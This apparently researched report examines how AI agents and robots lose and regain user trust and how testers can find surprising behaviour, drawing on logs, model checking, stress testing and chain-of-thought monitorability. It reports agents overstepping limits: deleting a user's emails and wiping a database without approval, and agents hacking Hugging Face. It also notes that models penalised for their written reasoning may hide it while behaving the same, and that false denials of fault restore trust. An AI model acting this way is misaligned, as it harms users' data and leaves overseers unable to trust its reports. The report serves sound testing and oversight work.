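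Their longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, supports the explanation less well. Scores fell by 6.35 points when players got no reason and by 5.79 when they got one. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two were nearly the same size.

An apology admits a fault, so it suits an error better than a sound decision. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) compared apologies with denials after a robot broke a promise, in a competitive game with 82 people. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, an apology could help repair trust when people blamed the failure on a lack of competence.

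Apologies and explanations are hard to separate. The partner with the weak sensor also admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly, and Kox and colleagues think this may have turned its explanation into an apology. In Jelínek and Fischer's game, trust rose again after the robot apologised, but the robot also behaved well afterwards, so the players may have responded to the apology, the better behaviour or both.

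*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how likely people are to move between high and low trust, depending on the robot's response. After a successful delivery, high trust always stayed high. When something had gone wrong, high trust stayed high with a probability of 0.74 if the robot gave a long explanation and 0.67 if it gave an apology and a promise. Long explanations also turned low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.10. Short explanations were slightly better at preserving high trust but did not repair low trust.

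The robot kept people's trust more often when it denied having made a mistake, apparently because people then blamed something else. Webb and colleagues describe a similar result in an experiment by Bai and Chen, where a navigation robot repaired trust best by blaming external factors for its failure. Such a message improves the user's mental model if the cause really was external, but produces over-trust if the robot was at fault. Comparing repair strategies by how much trust they restore can therefore favour a false denial over an honest admission.

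Trust also becomes harder to repair when failures continue. Esterwood and Robert, whose work Webb and colleagues review, tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises over several failures. None fully restored trust, although the failures may have come too close together for it to recover.

### How many successes make up for one failure?

A simple model shows why trust can take so long to recover. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an operator's trust is the probability that a robot's next trip will succeed, as the operator sees it. At first the operator knows nothing about the robot and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and represent it with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its average is

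trust = (1 + s) / (2 + s + w × f),

where *w* is the weight of a failure. If *w* is 1, the operator counts failures and successes equally, as Bayes' rule requires. If *w* is 5, the operator reacts to each failure as if it were five.

After 20 successes and no failures, trust is 21/22, or 0.955. Then the robot fails once.

| How the operator counts the failure | Trust after the failure | Successes needed to return to 0.955 |
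|---|---|---|
| Once | 21/23 = 0.913 | 21 |
| Five times | 21/27 = 0.778 | 105 |

An operator whose trust is 0.955 expects 21 successes for every failure, so it takes 21 successes to balance each failure the operator counts, and 105 to balance five.

Trust falls faster than it rises even when the operator gives successes and failures equal weight. The single failure lowers trust by about 0.042, and the next success raises it by less than 0.004. A sharp fall and slow recovery are therefore not enough to show that the operator overreacted.

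In the model, an operator who cared only about success would count an unexpected detour that worked as the 21st success, and their trust would rise slightly, from 0.955 to 0.957. When trust falls instead, the operator must be counting the surprise itself against the robot. For example, counting the detour as one success and half a failure would lower trust to 0.936, and the robot would need 10 more ordinary successes to restore it.

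Experiments have found that people lose trust faster than they regain it. Webb and colleagues cite a study by Alhaji and others in which trust in a robot rose gradually while it worked without errors and fell by a larger amount after each mistake. In their own firefighting game, players who received no reason lost 3.85 points of trust at the refusal and regained 1.95 over the next four ratings. Their loss was about eight times their average gain per rating, compared with about four times for players who received a reason. In the delivery model, people who heard a long explanation were also more likely to lose high trust (0.26) than to regain it (0.10).

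None of these figures gives a value for *w*, because even an operator with a weight of 1 would show a lopsided pattern, and ratings on a 10-point scale are not probabilities of success. The factor of five in the table is therefore an assumption. To estimate the weight, researchers would need to ask people for the chance of success after every trip, over records with different numbers of failures.

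### People who follow a robot after it fails

A single failure can reduce trust in a robot, but it doesn't always destroy it. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found a significant loss of trust after one failure in a navigation task. But in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues found that people followed a robot in an emergency after they had seen it fail. Jelínek and Fischer cite this work as evidence that users rely too much on autonomous systems and credit them with abilities they don't have.

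These findings can both be true, because people may follow a robot without trusting it much. Somebody who hears an alarm and doesn't know the building may see no better option. Kox and colleagues mention research in which people under a heavy mental load kept relying on a robot they trusted less. Or the people in the evacuation may never have lowered their trust as far as the failure justified. Either way, a robot that led them the wrong way would endanger them.

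The experiments on surprise often gave participants little choice about using the robot. Those following the robot to the riverbed had to stay close to it, and the firefighters needed their robot for some of the fires. Their ratings measured what they thought of the robot, but not whether they would have stopped using it if they could. In the delivery study, people were more likely to rely on the robot when their trust was high and when the task was less complex, so trust is only one influence on use. An operator who can easily switch a system off may do so after a surprise that someone without that option would tolerate.

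### When a loss of trust is warranted

Users are right to lose trust in a system when its action is good evidence that it will perform worse, or respect their wishes less, in future. A robot whose sensor misses an explosive deserves less trust in a minefield. If an agent sends an email without showing it to the user first, the user should expect that it may well do so again, but has no reason to doubt its ability to compare internship offers. The OpenClaw students distinguished between the two, and their trust rose from 3.10 for the email to 3.95 for the internships, which came next.

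An operator has good reason to worry about a robot that takes a reckless shortcut, even if it happens to arrive early. If the robot makes a sound choice and fails through bad luck, the operator has no such reason, unless the failure reveals a risk that the robot should have considered.

The most difficult case is a silent action whose cause the user can't see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of delivery robots have a navigation fault. Sound robots leave their planned path on 5% of trips and faulty ones on 50%. An operator who sees a robot leave its path should put the chance of a fault at

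(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 34%.

The robot then arrives safely. If sound robots succeed on 95% of such detours and faulty ones on 50%, the chance of a fault drops to 22%. That is still more than four times the original 5%, so an operator who reasons correctly can trust a sound robot less after a successful trip than before it.

Now suppose the operator knows that something blocked the path, and that sound robots leave a blocked path 90% of the time, compared with 50% for faulty ones. When the robot leaves the path, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 3%, so the detour is now a small reason to trust it more. This is why an explanation based on what the robot sensed can be so effective at maintaining trust, provided that the explanation is true.

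In the uninformed case, the operator's caution is reasonable, but it leads them to trust a sound robot less than they should. More experience with the robot may not correct this. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to think well of it. After working with it, they trusted it less and used it too little, even when it performed better than they did. This underuse disappeared when the researchers gave them continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own.

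## How can testers learn how a system makes its decisions?

An operator who sees only a robot's actions cannot tell a sound detour from a navigation fault. Testers who record only successes and failures have a similar problem. They learn how often the system failed in the test, but little about when it will fail for someone else. To predict that, they need to know how the system chooses its actions.

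### What 300 clean runs leave open

Suppose testers run an AI agent 300 times, with one action per run, and it never does anything unwanted. Its true rate of unwanted actions could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.)

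A rate of 1% matters to somebody who delegates a lot of work. If every action carries that risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one unwanted action in 50 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

The agent's true failure rate may be much lower, since 1% is only the highest rate that is plausible given the test results. But testers would need about 2,900 clean runs to bring the worst-case chance of a failure in 50 actions down to 5%. Testing alone is impractical for rare and serious failures. For military systems that contain explosives, Sparrow and colleagues note, analysts have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or even one in ten million. Showing one in a million by testing would take about three million clean runs.

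Sparrow and colleagues object mainly to the choice of test cases. The calculation assumes that each kind of case is as common in testing as it will be in real use. They think the proportions in real use are likely to be unknown for an autonomous system, even if no adversary is trying to make it fail. Summer Yue's trial of OpenClaw on a small inbox had this weakness, and more trials on small inboxes would not have helped.

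A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. An email agent deletes messages without permission in 10% of its tasks on large inboxes and never on small ones. If one test task in 100 uses a large inbox, the agent has a 74% chance of completing 300 tasks without an unauthorized deletion. In that case, the testers will report a rate below 1%. In an office where half the tasks involve large inboxes, the real rate is 5%, and someone who delegates 50 tasks has a 92% chance of losing messages. Testers would find the fault if they ran thousands more tasks with the same mix, but they would estimate its rate at 0.1%, which is 50 times too low for this office.

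Testers can't try every case because there are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions. The usual statistical designs don't guarantee coverage either, because small changes in the input can produce large changes in behaviour. Failures also may not be independent. Machines with the same design and training are likely to share faults, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way at the same time.

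Sparrow and colleagues conclude that nobody can show such a system is dependable by watching it from the outside. They still want extensive testing, much of it in simulation, but they want testers to see how the system reached each result.

### Tracing a fault to its source

In one proposed diagnosis, testers first ask whether the system could have done well at all. A Doppler radar, for example, picks out targets by their motion. It should find fast-moving targets easily, so if it misses them, engineers can repair it without giving anything up. Slow targets involve a trade-off, because a setting that ignores more false alarms from the wind also ignores more real targets. A stationary target may look just like its background, and then no setting will help. For many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy, so even this first step can be difficult.

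If the system should have done better, testers trace its decision from the sensors to the action. Much of the evidence is in the system's world model, the database of information about its surroundings and its own condition that it uses to make decisions.

| Where the fault may be | What testers need to record | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | The sensor output and the changes it causes in the world model | What was actually there |
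| **Reasoning** | The conclusions and predictions drawn from the world model | What a correct understanding of the situation would have been |
| **Choice of action** | The available actions and the one selected | The goals of the task, given what the system had concluded |
| **Division of work** | Alerts and handovers, and what the operator saw and did | What people can reliably do in that role |

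The order matters because testers can fairly call a choice bad only if the understanding behind it was right. In another example, an operator keeps missing a type of threat that the radar system is supposed to point out. The radar may not detect the threat. The software may misclassify it, decide that no warning is needed, or give the warning in an unsuitable way. Or the operator may overlook the warning. These five causes look the same to someone who knows only that the operator did not respond.

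Testers can find the stage that failed and still not know the cause. An image classifier trained on pictures of house cats and tigers may fail to recognise a cougar as a cat, even though its code and design have no errors. It needs better training data. A world model can also be accurate but incomplete. A car that measures only wheel grip may brake worse on ice than one that also measures the temperature, and fixing that might require another sensor.

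Recording a world model is difficult because it usually looks nothing like a person's picture of the scene. Testers have to translate it before they can compare it with reality, and they have to know which errors matter for the task. Sparrow and colleagues also acknowledge that some kinds of AI don't divide neatly into perception, reasoning and selection.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. Sparrow and colleagues had only press reports to go on when they published their paper three months later, so they could do no more than list possible explanations.

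They suggested that the software might have made a perception error, either misclassifying the woman as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudging where she was in relation to the road. It might have made a reasoning error by predicting that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger but left the braking to the operator, because the designers expected too many false alarms. They wrote that investigators would need the car's world model from before, during and after the crash to decide between these explanations.

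The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained that record from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes this sequence.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted for her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
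| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary and along the next lane, alternately | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
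| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Perception failed in a way that no one had guessed. The sensors detected the woman at about 350 feet, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes the failure to the software's changing classifications of her and predictions of her path, and does not suggest that the car measured her position wrongly.

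The wrong label need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid hitting a bicycle too. It became dangerous because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed and treated the object as new. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian and could use their past movement. The software therefore wrongly predicted that the woman would stay where she was or go along the road, not that she would get out of the way.

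The suggestion about false alarms was largely right for the last 1.2 seconds. Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, which gave the software time to check whether the danger was real and the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car could still avoid a collision after the second, it would brake as hard as the software allowed. If it could not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

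That design depended on an operator who was watching the road. The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a video. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about people's known tendency to monitor automation less carefully when it seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had begun to replace its two-person crews with single operators. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other.

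An outcome test would have recorded all of this as one failure, but Uber's engineers could see several faults in the log. They changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and they removed the one-second suppression. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version of the software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes fixed the faults in this crash, but weaker evidence about other situations, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a case its engineers had already studied.

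Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to deal with it. The labels may well have changed in some of those encounters too, but caused no harm because the person was farther away or the operator took over. If so, engineers could have found the fault before anyone died by searching the logs of uneventful trips for unstable labels. They could also have warned operators to expect trouble with people away from crosswalks, which is more useful to an operator than the fleet's average safety figure.

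### Cognitive instrumentation

The log from Tempe is an example of cognitive instrumentation, which the Department of Defense's guidebook describes as an emerging method for evaluating autonomous systems. The guidebook divides decisions into four stages, which military writers call the OODA loop: the system observes its surroundings, orients itself by interpreting what it observed, decides what to do and acts.

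Each stage needs its own tests:

- For observation, testers check the sensors for noise, bias and poor calibration, and see how the system responds when one fails.
- For orientation, they vary the initial settings and the world model to find out how much the interpretation depends on them.
- For decisions, they look at how the software resolves conflicts between goals and how it handles abnormal conditions or shortages of time and energy.
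- For action, they test whether the machine can physically carry out what the software has selected.

Testing the stages separately is not enough, because a delay or error in one can grow as it passes through the others, and an integrated system can fail even though every component works. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The guidebook also warns against giving each component ideal inputs, which can make the whole system look better than it is. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the car's standard emergency braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, but this result may be too favorable because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

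Cognitive instrumentation records sensor readings, the system's internal model of its environment and the steps that led to a decision. Developers have to build the recording tools into the system, and testers need software that makes the data readable, for example by marking the points where the system was uncertain. Testers can also change one condition at a time and see how the internal record changes. If this works, they can tell whether a failure came from a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, too little training data or faulty hardware. Developers can then find such problems before they become expensive, and operators can get a better account of what the system is likely to do.

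The recording tools add engineering work, complicate testing, and can produce more data than anyone can examine. Sparrow and colleagues add that military machines have little spare space, weight capacity or power for extra equipment. Even a complete recording may not make a learned component understandable, so testers may still need explainable AI, which is a set of techniques for describing a model's decisions in human terms. According to the guidebook, resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking. The guidebook gives reasons why the method should work, but no measurements of how many faults the method finds or how much it costs to find them.

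The guidebook warns that failure to understand the system's decision process can lead to user "surprise" and contribute to distrust, and it lists surprising behaviour in operation as a possible result of poor testing. It presents no data to show that poor understanding has these effects, but the claim is consistent with the experiments in which an unexplained detour lowered trust. Even if testers understand a decision, the operator will be just as surprised unless someone passes the explanation on.

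### Logs of AI agents

The same diagnosis works well for AI agents, which are in one way easier to examine than a car. Most of what a language model receives is text, so testers can save its exact input before each action and read it directly. The agent acts by sending requests to other programs, such as a command to delete a file, and an action log can record each request with its result.

These two records would have shown whether compaction had removed Yue's instruction to wait, as she said. From a list of deleted emails alone, testers could not tell whether the instruction was missing or the model had received it and acted against it. Storing instructions where compaction can't remove them would fix the first problem, but a model that disregards instructions needs further training or fewer permissions.

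In the Replit case, a tester would similarly check whether Jason Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code was in the text the model received just before it wiped the database. The division of work was also faulty in both cases, since the software let the agent delete things without approval.

An action log doesn't show why a model with the right information made the wrong choice. A single trained network does most of the processing, so testers have no separate reasoning module to instrument. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is the closest equivalent to the middle columns of the Uber log.

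### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers test it through the model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If an inserted mistake in a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so testers can't assume that faithfulness measured in one setting holds in others.

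Some evidence is encouraging. In one experiment reviewed in *Lie to Me*, the written reasoning of three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, was substantially more faithful than that of comparable models not trained to reason at length. But the researchers tested only one kind of influence, hints that invited the model to agree with the user, on one collection of multiple-choice questions. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever further training they receive. This makes it more likely that the written steps affect the answer, but other things may affect it too.

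An agent's written reasoning can be accurate but omit something a tester needs to know. For example, an agent choosing a supplier might compare prices correctly without mentioning that a sentence hidden in one supplier's web page also influenced its choice. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what influenced the model or what it is about to do. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) bases its argument on this distinction.

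*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability in different ways. To measure faithfulness, a second model reads the first model's answer and reasoning, then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly changed question. The reasoning counts as more faithful the more it improves these predictions. This is close to what users need, because they also want to predict what the system will do in the next case.

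To measure monitorability, the researchers make a change that alters the model's answer, then test whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect the influence. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0 because the second share is 0. As the paper's title indicates, training a model to reason more concisely does not always damage either property.

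Developers report that the written reasoning of their newest models is harder to monitor, which gives testers more cause for concern. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published report on the model's tests, that Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote this statement and a milder one from Google DeepMind, which found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but its reasoning still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

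One possible reason for the change at OpenAI is the model's architecture. According to press reports, it lets Astra do more of its reasoning without putting it into words, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may leave out the incriminating parts and keep behaving the same way.

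Written reasoning is useful to testers for what it adds to the action log. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report how much it adds by comparing a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions with one that sees only the actions. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the system had been running. That is the company's own judgement after the event, but it suggests that reasoning can reveal more than a pass-or-fail result, at least while models still write it down.

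Outsiders can do little to check such claims. Davies and Bearman consider five measures necessary. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, although at least one company has reported each measure. Most of the results come from the companies' private tests. Companies also have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

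### Looking inside the model and running it again

Interpretability research tries to work out a model's reasons from its internal numbers, without relying on what the model writes. In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues described techniques that could sometimes explain a trained component in human terms, but only for testers with detailed access to its structure and weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Outside testers of commercial models usually lack this access. Davies and Bearman want developers to preserve models' written reasoning because they do not treat any other method as a ready substitute for it.

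Testers without that access can still experiment with the inputs. To check the explanation for Yue's emails, they could restore the agent to the moment just before the deletions and run it repeatedly, half the time with her instruction missing from the summary and half with it put back. They need repeated runs because a language model may respond differently to the same text. If the agent deleted emails in 18 of 20 runs without the instruction and in none of 20 with it, that would be convincing evidence that the missing instruction caused the deletions, whatever reasons the agent gave.

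The same experiment would provide much weaker evidence about whether the repaired agent was safe. After 20 clean runs, the unwanted deletion rate could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation used for the 300 clean runs.

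## How can testers find the actions that will surprise users?

A surprise depends on both the system's action and the user's expectation, so testers have to sample both. Rerunning OpenClaw on Summer Yue's inbox could show what made it delete her emails, but not whether other users would have expected the deletions. An engineer who knew that compaction can drop instructions might have. A survey could show what users believe about the system, but testers would still have to check those beliefs against the system to find out which are wrong.

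Users' expectations depend on what they know and what they can see at the time. If testers recruit only experienced users and show them the system's full state, they will miss actions that would surprise a newcomer with a poor display.

### Comparing a design with the user's beliefs

When a system follows written rules, testers can look for surprises before anyone builds it. They describe the system as a state machine, which is a list of the conditions it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. They describe the user's beliefs about the system the same way. A program called a model checker then works through every reachable combination of system state and user belief, and reports any sequence of events that leads to a mismatch.

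*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrates this on the autopilot that flew through 5,000 feet. That happened during a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a constant vertical speed. A separate setting, altitude capture, determines whether the climb will stop at the selected altitude. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarms altitude capture, since the new mode does that job. A pilot with a simpler understanding of the system could reasonably believe that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it.

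The model checker found this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

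In the third row, the pilot wrongly believes that capture is still armed, but correctly expects the aircraft to level off. The surprise comes in the fourth row, where adjusting the vertical speed also cancels the levelling-off, so nothing remains to stop the climb. A moment earlier, the same adjustment would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed. To find such cases, Rushby gave the checker one condition that must always hold: the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is in its levelling-off mode. The checker found the violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

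Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft starts to hold its altitude. When Rushby put their repair into his model, the checker found a new mismatch. If the pilot interrupted a climb by telling the aircraft to hold its current altitude, the repaired autopilot would disarm capture while the pilot still thought it was armed.

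Rushby fixed that too, and the checker found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during levelling-off, the pilot would think capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would continue to level off. He made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and no mismatches remained. The final model had only seven states: three ordinary pitch modes with capture armed, the same three with it disarmed, and levelling off. Even in a system this small, repairing one surprise created another that two experts had not reported.

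The method can also test a display. Rushby added an event that makes the pilot misremember whether capture is armed, which produced many mismatches. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot checks it before every action. With the light, none of the pilot's own actions led to a surprise. Assuming that the pilot always checks the light is optimistic, because some of Sarter and Woods's pilots were slow to notice a missing indicator.

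Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, ask whether the interface and training material give a user enough information to do a specified task without ambiguity. If the cockpit showed only the pitch mode, the display would read "vertical speed" whether or not capture was armed, but the aircraft would level off if it was armed and keep climbing if it was not. Even a pilot who knew the rules perfectly could not predict the result from this display, so the designers would have to change it. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann found a situation of this kind in an autopilot then in use.

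The main weakness of formal comparison is that testers have to guess what users believe. Rushby thinks plausible beliefs, taken from training materials or suggested by human-factors specialists, are good enough for finding error-prone designs. But the checker can't reveal a misconception nobody thought to describe. The method also doesn't cover pilots who are overloaded or recall the wrong rule under pressure.

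Rushby's model of the system is also simplified. It records only whether the aircraft is near the selected altitude, not its height, and he does not claim that it matches the real autopilot. He argues that checking every case of a simplified model generally finds more faults than trying some cases of the real system. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, not cockpits. Checkers in those fields routinely handle tens of millions of states. Model checking and simulation can also support each other. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined them to look for automation surprises early in design.

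Nobody can write down a language model as a short list of states, but the software around it follows written rules. Yue's case has the same structure as the altitude capture. Given the rule for compaction and her belief that an instruction stays in force until the user cancels it, a checker could have found the mismatch between them without running the language model.

### Searching for abrupt changes

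When testers don't know a system's rules, they can look for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Users generalise from the cases they have seen, so they are likely to be wrong just beyond such a boundary. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) warns that testers, too, can't infer what a black-box system will do in situations they haven't tried. The Department of Defense's guidebook includes automated outlier search and boundary testing among its methods.

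To run a boundary search, testers need a simulator or a safe copy of the system, a list of conditions to vary and a way to measure behaviour. For example, an email agent might wait for approval in an inbox of 1,000 messages but delete without approval in one of 9,000. Testers try 5,000 next, then keep halving the gap between the largest inbox where the agent waited and the smallest where it didn't. Ten tests narrow the gap from 8,000 messages to about 8, whereas trying every eighth inbox size would take about 1,000 tests.

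Halving the gap works only if the behaviour changes just once within it. An agent's responses vary from run to run, so testers might need 20 runs at each size, or 200 runs for ten sizes. The search becomes much harder when several conditions matter together. Six conditions with ten settings each give a million combinations, so search programs use the results so far to choose which combination to try next.

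In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) show that even a small change can matter. They added random points to 1,000 frames of laser-scanner data for Baidu's Apollo driving software, placing them outside the area of road that the software was supposed to examine. The extra points should not have made the software detect fewer obstacles inside that area.

| Random points added | Frames in which the software reported fewer obstacles |
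|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

Few passengers would expect specks beside the road to stop the software from detecting an obstacle on it. Zhou and Sun tested only obstacle detection, so the percentages don't measure how often a car would have hit something. Testers can use their approach without knowing the correct answer for each frame, because they only compare two answers that ought to agree.

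Testers can search for outliers, which are individual runs that differ from others under nearly the same conditions. If an agent usually edits three files for a certain task but once edits forty, testers should read the log of that run. A person has to judge whether the unusual run was right, but even if it was, it may still surprise the user.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or another vehicle's movements. It learns by trial and error which sequences cause a failure, and it scores each sequence that does by

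log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ,

where each p is the probability of one disturbance. The highest score belongs to the failure that is most likely to happen in practice. If three independent disturbances with a 10% chance each would cause one crash, and two such disturbances would cause another, the search prefers the second, because its probability is 1% and not 0.1%.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a prototype system that warns pilots of an impending collision, searching for the most likely sequences of events leading to a near miss. The paper also describes a variant that finds failures that occur in one system but not another. This is useful for finding surprises after a software update, because operators base their expectations on the version they know. Testers could also search for any action that differs between versions, whether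 or not it is a failure.

Errors in the simulator carry over to all these searches, which vary only the conditions that testers thought to include. A tester who had not heard of compaction might never have varied the size of the inbox. The searches also don't show which boundaries users already know about, so testers still have to find that out. A driver who expects a camera to work poorly in fog, for example, will not be surprised at that boundary.

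### Asking people to predict

Testers can find these actions most directly by asking users what the system will do and comparing their answers with what it does. Sarter and Woods tested users this way with their question about abandoning a takeoff.

For a prediction test, testers need people with the same training and view of the system as future users, and situations drawn from everyday work and from any boundaries that a search has found. They show participants each situation up to the point where the system might act, then ask what it will do next and how sure they are. Participants should be able to answer "nothing", since many surprises happen when the system doesn't act. The testers then run the system in the same situations and list each one with the share of participants who predicted wrongly.

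When an agent's behavior varies between runs, a single guess about what it will do is a poor measure of how well someone understands it. If the agent asks for approval in 70% of runs, even someone who understands it perfectly will guess wrong 30% of the time. Testers can avoid this problem by asking people for the probability of each action. In this example, 70% would show an accurate mental model, and someone who says 99% is likely to be surprised when the agent acts without asking.

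Asking people whether they understand a system is no substitute for testing whether they can predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict the outputs of programs that classify text and tables of data. In one kind of test, people studied examples and then predicted outputs for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its output and predicted the new output after the input was changed. Only two of the explanation methods clearly helped, each in one kind of test. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped. The programs only sorted inputs into categories, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can predict an agent that takes many steps, but people could easily feel informed about such an agent and still predict its actions incorrectly.

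Testers then have to decide which surprises to deal with first. The table ranks four situations for an email agent, using invented numbers. The cost column is the time a user needs to deal with an unexpected action, and the last column is the product of the other three.

| Situation | Times per 1,000 tasks | Wrong predictions | Minutes lost per surprise | Minutes lost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
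| Deletes emails in bulk after compaction | 2 | 90% | 600 | 1,080 |
| Sends a requested email without a preview | 150 | 60% | 10 | 900 |
| Saves an extra file | 300 | 70% | 1 | 210 |
| Asks for approval before archiving | 100 | 10% | 2 | 20 |

The extra file causes the most surprises, 210, and the bulk deletion causes the fewest, about 2. But the deletion ranks first by total time lost. That ranking depends on how often the deletion happens, which is hard to measure. If it happened once per 1,000 tasks, the time lost would be 540 minutes, and it would rank below the missing preview. Some harms also can't be measured in minutes. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong person may do damage that no amount of work can undo, so testers should look at the worst cases separately from the averages.

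Asking people what happens next may understate how much a system would surprise them, because the question prompts them to consider possibilities they would ignore while busy. The test can also teach participants about the system, unless testers withhold the answers until the end. And it covers only the situations participants are shown, which for an AI agent are a tiny fraction of those it might encounter.

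### Auditing AI agents before release

AI developers have begun to automate the search for unexpected behaviour. In a behavioural audit, they give an agent a task, simulated tools and a simulated user, then examine what the agent does. The tools can imitate a mailbox or a company's files, so the agent can delete everything without harming anyone.

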